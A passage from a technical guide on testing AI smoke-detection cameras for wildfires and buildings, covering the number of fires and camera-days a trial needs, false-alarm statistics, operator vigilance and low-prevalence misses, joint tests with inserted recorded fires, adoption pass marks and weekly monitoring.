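These must be separate fires, and a fire the system detects after the required time counts as a miss. The looser limit suggested earlier, 80% within 10 minutes, is much easier to demonstrate because detecting 14 out of 14 fires in time is enough.

Few sites have 59 fires in a season. The area around the Alberta tower has about 20 wildfires a year, so a trial on that tower alone would take roughly three years, and the vendor would have replaced the software by then. A buyer can run the trial on several towers far enough apart to cover different fires, share results with other agencies that use the same version, or light test fires. Otherwise, it is more honest to make a weaker claim, such as a miss rate below 15%, which requires 19 fires without a miss. The team should also report wildfires and test fires separately, since good results on 50 easy test fires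 could hide a poor record on nine wildfires.

### How many days a trial needs

False alarms accumulate faster than fires. If they occur at random and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and a trial with k false alarms has an approximate 95% interval of

(k ± 1.96 × √k) / camera-days

Exact Poisson limits are better when there are fewer than about 20 false alarms. For FireHawk's 11 false alarms, the limits are 5.5 and 19.7, or 0.07 to 0.26 a day. If the installation is treated as one camera, its measured rate of 0.14 a day would be below a maximum of 0.2 per camera-day, but the trial was too short to show that the true rate is also below it.

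If a trial produces no false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3 divided by the number of camera-days. This formula assumes that false alarms are independent, which they are not. By the formula, 15 cameras could show a rate below 0.2 per camera per day after a single day without a false alarm, but a clear day would not test them in fog.

In a larger, invented example, 30 cameras run for 90 days, or 2,700 camera-days, and raise 540 false alarms, a rate of 0.2 per camera-day. The Poisson interval is 0.18 to 0.22. Now suppose the network had 2 false alarms on each of 81 clear days and 42 on each of 9 foggy days. The total is the same, but the variance of the daily counts is 24 times what a Poisson distribution would predict. The interval widens by a factor of the square root of 24, to between 0.12 and 0.28, and it should be wider still if the foggy days came in one or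 two long spells.

A live trial gives more reliable results when it runs for more days, in more kinds of weather. Doubling the number of cameras on the same hills adds little, because the same fog covers them all. The nine-day live run described earlier had 585 camera-days but covered only nine days of weather. In August 2021, seven vendors took part in a one-week exercise with existing tower cameras in Alberta, according to FPInnovations. A week is long enough to compare how several systems handle the same pictures, but not to estimate how many false alarms any of them would raise in a year.

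To calculate an interval from real data, the team can use the bootstrap from the image-set checks but draw whole days, each covering the entire network, instead of individual fires. If bad weather lasts for several days at a time, the team should draw whole weeks.

### What working networks publish

Networks already in service have far more fires and camera-days than any trial could collect. What they mostly publish is successes.

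CAL FIRE reports that ALERTCalifornia detected 3,600 fires in 2025, more than half of them before any emergency call. This is the largest such count and good evidence that the cameras are useful, but it doesn't establish the miss rate or the number of false alarms. The miss rate would be 10% if 4,000 fires had been in view that year and 50% if 7,200 had.

The same problem affects reports of time gained. PG&E has more than 600 cameras with automatic detection, and its *The science behind wildfire safety* mentions alerts that came before the first emergency call "in some cases". In an earlier pilot in Sonoma County, California, the director of the dispatch centre told ABC7 News that many alerts arrived within minutes or moments of the calls, and several slightly before them. In Arizona, an official at the utility Arizona Public Service told Scientific American that Pano AI had consistently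 detected fires before people called, sometimes by 10 to 25 minutes. That is much less than the 45-minute average that a utility meteorologist in the same state gave in 2026. The service may have improved, or the two people may have had different fires in mind. Either way, such figures leave out the fires that the cameras missed.

Xcel Energy, a utility that uses Pano AI in Colorado and several other states, has now brought it to Wisconsin. An official at Wisconsin's natural resources department described a fire that the cameras detected and crews contained at 3.12 acres the same afternoon. This account shows that the alert reached someone who could act on it, but hardly anyone publicises the fires that cameras miss.

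EPRI's account of the 2021 pilot is much closer to what a buyer needs. The utilities had access to 15 camera stations, and the plan was to count false negatives as well as false positives. The system detected 60% of a set of test fires within 4 minutes of the first visible smoke and 85% within 10 minutes. The utilities received about 50 wildfire alerts, of which more than 90% were correct.

The 85% would meet the requirement of 80% within 10 minutes, but EPRI doesn't give the number of test fires. The 95% interval would run from 62% to 97% with 20 fires, and from 76% to 91% with 100. It is also unclear whether the system detected the other 15% late or missed them entirely. The false-positive rate of 0.37% has no stated unit. If it is a share of images, and each station takes one panorama a minute, the software would wrongly flag about five a day per station, which Pano AI's analysts would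 have to remove. The 90% applies only to what remained after the analysts' review.

A network could fill most of these gaps with records that it probably keeps already. For each season, it would need to publish the number of fires in the cameras' view, taken from a list compiled without the cameras, and how many of those the system detected within 10 and 30 minutes. It would also need to publish the camera-days in service and the number of false alerts before and after staff checked them. An agency that logs both emergency calls and camera alerts could make a first estimate of the detection rate in a few days. The estimate would be biased towards fires that people notice, but it would still be more useful to a buyer than another year's total of fires detected early.

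### What product approval adds for cameras in buildings

A buyer of cameras for a warehouse or tunnel may hope to avoid a live trial by choosing a certified product. Standards for video fire detectors include the international specification ISO/TS 7240-29 and FM 3232, from the American certifier FM Approvals. In certification tests, a laboratory lights standard fires under controlled conditions and checks that the detector responds. A pass shows that the product can detect those fires and behaves consistently, so buyers have good reason to exclude products that fail.

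No standard fire or standard source of false alarms can represent every building. For example, the American standard for household smoke alarms, ANSI/UL 217, gained a test in which the alarm must not respond too readily to a hamburger under the grill. Mensch, Veley and Cleary (2024) compared newer alarms with older designs in several cooking scenarios and found that the newer ones, as a group, were not clearly better at ignoring cooking smoke. They still consider the hamburger test a worthwhile baseline, because the standard also includes stricter fire tests for newer alarms, which a manufacturer could otherwise pass by making the alarm too sensitive.

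Cameras can fail in many more ways than a ceiling smoke alarm. Forklift lights, welding, steam, sunlight through a roof window or a new stack of pallets in front of the lens can all cause errors, and these conditions vary by building. FPInnovations has developed a standard test procedure for short-range detectors that protect places such as timber railway bridges, substations and camps, because agencies want some assurance before installation that the products work as their developers claim. Such a procedure can replace the vendor's own demonstration, but only a trial on the site's cameras will show how often local conditions, such as evening sun, cause false alarms.

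Test fires are easier to arrange indoors than on a hillside. If the fire service agrees, testers can place a small tray of burning fuel or a smoke generator where a real fire might start. Measuring false alarms still takes a long trial, as it does outdoors. A warehouse trial should cover at least a full cycle of the building's routine, including night shifts, cleaning, deliveries and the weeks when the sun is low. A real fire will almost certainly not occur during the trial, so the estimate of the miss rate has to come entirely from test fires, and 59 small fires is a lot to ask of a building's owner.

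## Testing the staff and the system together

Nobody relies on the alerts in a shadow trial, so the trial can't show what staff will do with them. An alert helps only if someone opens it, recognises the fire and sends a crew. The share of fires that a control room acts on because of the system is therefore

share acted on = share of fires the system flags × share of those alerts that staff accept

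If the system flags 90% of fires and staff accept 90% of those alerts, the control room acts on 81% of fires. Lowering the threshold might raise the share flagged to 95%, but staff who face more false alarms may dismiss more of the real ones. If they then accept only 80% of the alerts for real fires, the control room acts on 76% of fires, fewer than at the original threshold. To match the original 81%, staff would have to accept about 85% of those alerts.

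The number of fires that operators report can matter more than the number the software detects. In the 2010 Australian trial, FireWatch's software flagged nine of the twelve test fires by the company's own count, but its operators passed on only four of them.

### Attention during long watches

Many experiments have found that people miss more signals the longer they keep a monotonous watch. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the first major laboratory studies to Mackworth in 1948. Mackworth's air force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. A review, *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

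Evidence from real work is scarcer, and it conflicts. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, found only four earlier studies of people doing their actual jobs. Wartime radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, but a later group of 16 did not. Airport screeners who worked for up to an hour, with breaks when they wanted them, detected as many test items as those who stopped after 20 minutes. In Norwegian breast screening, detected cancers fell by 5% and false positives by 19% over the first 100 cases of a session.

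Taylor-Phillips and colleagues then analysed the work of 360 experts who examined X-rays of 1.07 million women in England. The experts found the same share of cancers throughout 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. They also became faster as they went on, and the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%.

These experts set their own pace and chose their own breaks. An officer who opens alerts one at a time works in a similar way on a quiet day, while someone who watches live pictures all night has a task closer to Mackworth's. This partly supports Govil and colleagues' argument, which they did not test, that checking alerts is easier than staring at feeds. *Control Room Operators' Cue Utilization Predicts Cognitive Resource Consumption* also cites evidence that warning signals help people who monitor for long periods. A control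 room can record its staff's results for each hour of the shift to see whether their performance declines, rather than assume that it does or doesn't after 30 minutes.

### Real fires among many false alarms

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. If staff missed real alerts at the same rates, and the system flagged 90% of fires, they would act on 84% of fires when half the alerts were real and 63% when 1% were.

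False alarms can therefore cause missed fires even when staff have plenty of time, because they make real fires a smaller share of the alerts. But a detector removes most of the fire-free images before anyone looks. In the nine-day live run, 21% of alerts showed a real fire, a far higher share than among the frames the cameras took. The rarity of fires should therefore affect staff who check alerts less than staff who watch the feeds.

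Experience doesn't seem to stop people from missing rare targets. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe gave breast-imaging specialists the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% in ordinary clinical work and 12% in a set where cancers were common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

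Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and more than one cause may be at work. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that when targets are rare, people become much readier to answer "nothing there", while their ability to distinguish targets from other things hardly changes. This suggests that more training in what smoke looks like won't solve the problem, and that staff need a rule about how much doubt justifies a second look. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 members of the public and attributed most misses to wandering attention. The natural remedy for that would be shorter or more varied shifts.

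The size of the effect in a control room is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they were right, feedback that control rooms can seldom give. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals favoured striking results. The standard experiment shows still displays in separate trials of about two seconds, as Paavola and Moore (2025) point out in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes*, whereas a fire officer can wait for the next frame.

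### Ignoring alarms and trusting them too much

After many false alarms, staff may stop responding to alerts, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. CASRA (2021), a centre for security research, describes this effect among people who work with automatic detection and notes that designers usually accept more false alarms to reduce misses, but it gives no figures. Direct evidence from fire cameras is also thin, and consists mainly of Govil's remark after a year of operation that users tolerate fewer false positives than they claim. A tester should count unopened alerts separately from alerts that staff opened and wrongly dismissed. Cutting false alarms may reduce both, but a better picture on the screen can only reduce wrong dismissals.

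Staff can also rely on the system too much. For example, they may accept every alert, which sends crews out when the system mistakes clouds for smoke. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) note in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* that the person remains the final decision maker even when a model suggests the answer, but a person who always agrees with the model adds no check.

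The other form is to stop looking for fires that the system hasn't flagged. Suppose staff used to find 60% of fires by watching the feeds, and the new system leads them to 81%. If they keep watching and find three in ten of the remaining fires, the total rises to 87%, but if they stop watching, it stays at 81%. If they also accept fewer than two-thirds of the real alerts, they find fewer fires than they did before they had the system.

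None of the fire-camera trials described so far measured this loss. It may be larger in buildings, where guards mostly watch for intruders. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, a study of security-camera operators, cites evidence that people are more likely to overlook an unexpected event if it doesn't resemble what they are looking for. A guard who leaves fire to the software might well overlook a thin haze in a corridor.

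### SmokeyNet's comparison with people

In the comparison described earlier, three lab members judged one image from each of SmokeyNet's 62 test fires. Their accuracy was 78.5%, their recall 74.4% and their precision 93.5%, while SmokeyNet's precision was 89.8%.

Dewangan and colleagues conclude that SmokeyNet has higher recall than people but lower precision. The viewers' precision was probably higher because smoke was more common in their images than in the full test set. Judging by their scores, the viewers wrongly flagged about 12% of the clear images. If smoke had been as common in their images as in the full set, their precision would have been about 87%, slightly below SmokeyNet's. Each viewer saw only about 19 clear images, so 12% is two or three mistakes, too few to show whether people or SmokeyNet raise fewer false alarms.

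The viewers' scores are also weak evidence of how well a trained operator would do with live video. The viewers had two still frames a minute apart, whereas an operator can zoom in, look at another camera or wait. Dewangan and colleagues also scored the viewers against labels made with hindsight. Most of the images showed smoke, so the scores could hardly reflect the effect of smoke being rare, and the viewers didn't have to answer phones while they watched.

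The viewers also didn't see the model's alerts, so their recall can't serve as the acceptance rate in the formula. Multiplying SmokeyNet's recall of 76.5% by the viewers' 74.4% gives 57%, which would be right only if the model and the people made unrelated mistakes, but both tend to miss faint smoke at the start of a fire. Staff would probably accept more than 74.4% of the smoke frames that SmokeyNet flags, because the model would already have left out many of the hardest ones.

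### What the alert shows

The way an alert presents the evidence affects how many fires staff dismiss. Volunteers from the Forest Fire Lookout Association in San Diego reviewed alerts for Govil and colleagues and reported new fires to the agencies. They advised the team to include a sequence of recent images, because even trained lookouts sometimes can't tell from a single image whether there is a fire. Govil and colleagues also found that when a small square of an image puzzled them, seeing the full image often resolved the doubt, and that a few images taken a minute apart resolved many of the remaining cases.

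Software benefits from sequences too. *STV-FSANet* (Ghimire, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that follows each suspicious patch through a surveillance video before it confirms an alarm. The program correctly rejected 90.2% of the false fire and smoke patches in the test, and after one second of video its scores were within half a percentage point of their final values. These results don't show how much a sequence helps people, and smoke on a distant hillside takes minutes to change visibly. A buyer can measure the benefit to staff by giving some of them single images and others short sequences of the same events, then comparing their errors and the time they take.

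People who search for rare things sometimes realise a moment later that they answered too quickly. A button that reopens the last dismissed alert lets them correct the mistake and takes little work to add.

### A joint test on real shifts

A joint test compares how many fires the control room finds with and without the system. Staff work their normal shifts, including nights, and keep their other duties. The participants should include newcomers as well as the best observers because, according to CASRA, people who perform worse without automation benefit more from it, provided it is reliable.

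Real fires are too rare to fill such a test, so the trial team inserts recorded ones. Airports have long done something similar. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes how software adds stored images of weapons and bombs to X-rays of real luggage to make threats less rare, give screeners feedback and measure their performance. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* reports that a researcher proposed using simulated threats with building cameras to make staff more likely to notice real ones. It also describes experiments in which 108 people trained for half an hour and then watched for two hours.

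For fire cameras, the test could work as follows:

1. Collect recordings of fires from the control room's own cameras, including small and distant ones, and exclude any that the developer used for training. Include fires that the software misses, since these show whether staff still watch for themselves.

2. Tell managers and staff that the test will take place, but not when each fire will appear. A supervisor keeps the list and stops any crew from leaving for a recorded fire.

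3. Play each recording in place of that camera's live picture, at the same hour and in similar weather. Someone outside the test watches the real picture meanwhile, in case a fire starts there. The recording also goes through the software, so that the alert arrives with its usual delay.

4. Leave the ordinary alerts in place, false alarms included. On some quiet days, add false alarms saved from foggy days to see how staff cope with a heavy load.

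5. Decide by lot which shifts work with the system and which without it. Each team works both kinds of shift, and different teams see the same recordings, so neither side gets the easier fires. On shifts without the system, the software still runs out of sight, and the supervisor passes on any real fire it finds.

Inserted fires can make staff more alert. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 participants, adding displays with known targets raised the share of displays containing a target from 20% to 40%, and detection on the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a type of target that never appeared in the extra displays. A joint test with many inserted fires may therefore overstate how well staff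 will perform afterwards, and a test with only large plumes may train them to look for large plumes.

It helps to keep inserted fires rare, perhaps three a day in a room that receives 120 alerts, and to continue inserting them at the same rate after the system enters service, so that the test matches working conditions. Continuing the insertions may also improve detection, but the evidence is mixed. In an earlier study described in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, bursts of common targets were the only one of seven remedies that helped, and they also raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no such rise. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases were no better than having two people check every image, so a second reviewer for doubtful alerts is also worth testing.

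### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to decision | Minutes from the first visible smoke to the decision to send a crew, for both kinds of shift; with the system, also the minutes from the alert's arrival |
| Fires wrongly dismissed | Flagged fires that staff opened and rejected, with those they never opened counted separately |
| Unflagged fires found | Fires that staff found without an alert |
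| False alarms passed on | Fire-free alerts for which staff would have sent a crew |
| Workload | Alerts per person per hour, the longest queue, delays in answering calls, and a short rating by staff after each shift |

Evaluators should report both the median time staff take to reach a decision and the time within which they decide 90% of cases, because a few alerts that wait half an hour can matter more than the typical one.

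Here is an invented result with 100 recorded fires in each row. "In time" means within 10 minutes of the first visible smoke.

| Shifts | Flagged by the system | Flagged fires accepted in time | Other fires found in time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the system | – | – | 55 of 100 | 55% |
| With the system, ordinary alert rate | 90 | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84% |
| With the system, foggy-day alert rate | 90 | 63 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 64% |

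At the ordinary alert rate, the system adds 29 percentage points (95% interval about 17 to 41). At the foggy-day rate, it adds 9 points (interval −5 to 23), so it may not help on such days. The software flagged 90 fires in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not have shown the difference.

Inserting 100 fires at three a day takes about five weeks per row. If staff accept 90 of 100 flagged fires, the true acceptance rate could be between 82% and 95%, so a much shorter test would be of little use. Such intervals are calculated as if the fires were independent, and should be wider if a few people made most of the decisions.

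### The decision to adopt

The control room should write down its pass marks before the joint test begins. These are in addition to the limits for the software and might look like this (again, all figures are invented).

| Result | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Fires found in time, compared with shifts without the system | A gain whose 95% interval lies above zero |
| Flagged fires that staff accept | At least 90%, with the lower end of the interval above 80% |
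| Time from alert to decision | Within 3 minutes for 90% of alerts |
| Alerts still unopened after 10 minutes | At most 1%, including the busiest hours |
| False alarms passed on to crews | At most one a month |

The system in the invented example would pass at the ordinary alert rate but fail at the foggy-day rate. It would be sensible to adopt it with a written exception for fog. When fog covers more than a certain number of cameras, staff would stop relying on the system and go back to scanning the feeds on a schedule. Other exceptions might cover darkness, a dirty lens or a camera installed within the past two weeks. The screen should mark the affected cameras, because staff on a busy shift won't remember a written list.

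Some services leave the first check to the vendor. *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) describes a case in Arizona where analysts ruled out cloud and dust before alerting the utility and the state forest service. In such cases, the pass marks have to cover the analysts too, and the contract should set how many are on duty during the worst hours.

The existing lookouts, patrols and camera watch should continue unchanged until the system meets the marks, and it is wise to reduce them in stages after that. Lookouts find some of the fires that the cameras miss, and their logs are among the few records of those misses. If an agency closes its towers when it switches on the alerts, its count of missed fires could fall simply because nobody is left to report them.

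### When to test again

A pass applies to one version of the software, on particular cameras, with particular staff. Most changes call for only part of the testing.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Model update | Run the old and new versions on the same saved recordings, then side by side on live cameras; repeat the joint test if the number or kind of false alarms changes noticeably |
| New threshold, masked area or grouping rule | Run the saved recordings and recalculate the alert load; repeat the joint test if staff will receive many more alerts |
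| Moved, replaced or refocused camera | Count false alarms in the new view and check detection with a test smoke; don't rely on that camera until then |
| New season | Count false alarms and measure workload in the first weeks; insert fires recorded in that season's light and weather |
| New alert screen, shift pattern or many new staff | Repeat the joint test, even though the software is the same |

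Vendors often run their software on their own servers and can update it without the customer knowing. The contract should require notice of updates, and the control room can also check for changes by running the same few recordings through the system every week. If a recording that scored 0.71 last week scores 0.64 today, something in the system has changed.

### Weekly figures that reveal decline

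Six figures are enough for a weekly check, and the system's logs should supply most of them:

- false alarms per camera-day, for each camera
- the share of alerts that staff accept
- the time to decision and the number of unopened alerts
- the share of inserted fires that staff accept
- fires in view that someone else reported first, including any whose alert staff had dismissed
- the hours each camera was out of service

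The number of false alarms, the number of alerts staff accept, and the results from the inserted fires have to be read together. A fall in false alarms isn't necessarily an improvement, because a dirty lens or a frozen picture would also cause one. If staff accept fewer alerts while false alarms stay level, there may have been fewer fires, or staff may have become careless. Checking whether staff still accept alerts for the inserted fires helps to distinguish the two.

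Weekly numbers are small, so the control room needs a rule for when to react. With 21 inserted and flagged fires a week and a true acceptance rate of 90%, staff will wrongly dismiss about two a week. They will dismiss six or more by chance in only about one week in 70, so six is a reasonable trigger for a review. If the true acceptance rate drops to 75%, this rule has a 43% chance of detecting the drop in any one week and a 90% chance within four weeks. Smaller declines take longer to detect and are easier to see in monthly or seasonal totals.

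Someone also has to collect and compare the figures from every site. The US government's audit office recommended that the airport security agency collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally (GAO, 2016). A fire agency with several control rooms could do the same. If one room dismisses twice as many inserted fires as another that uses the same software, the cause is probably its staffing, training or alert load, and a new model is unlikely to fix the problem.
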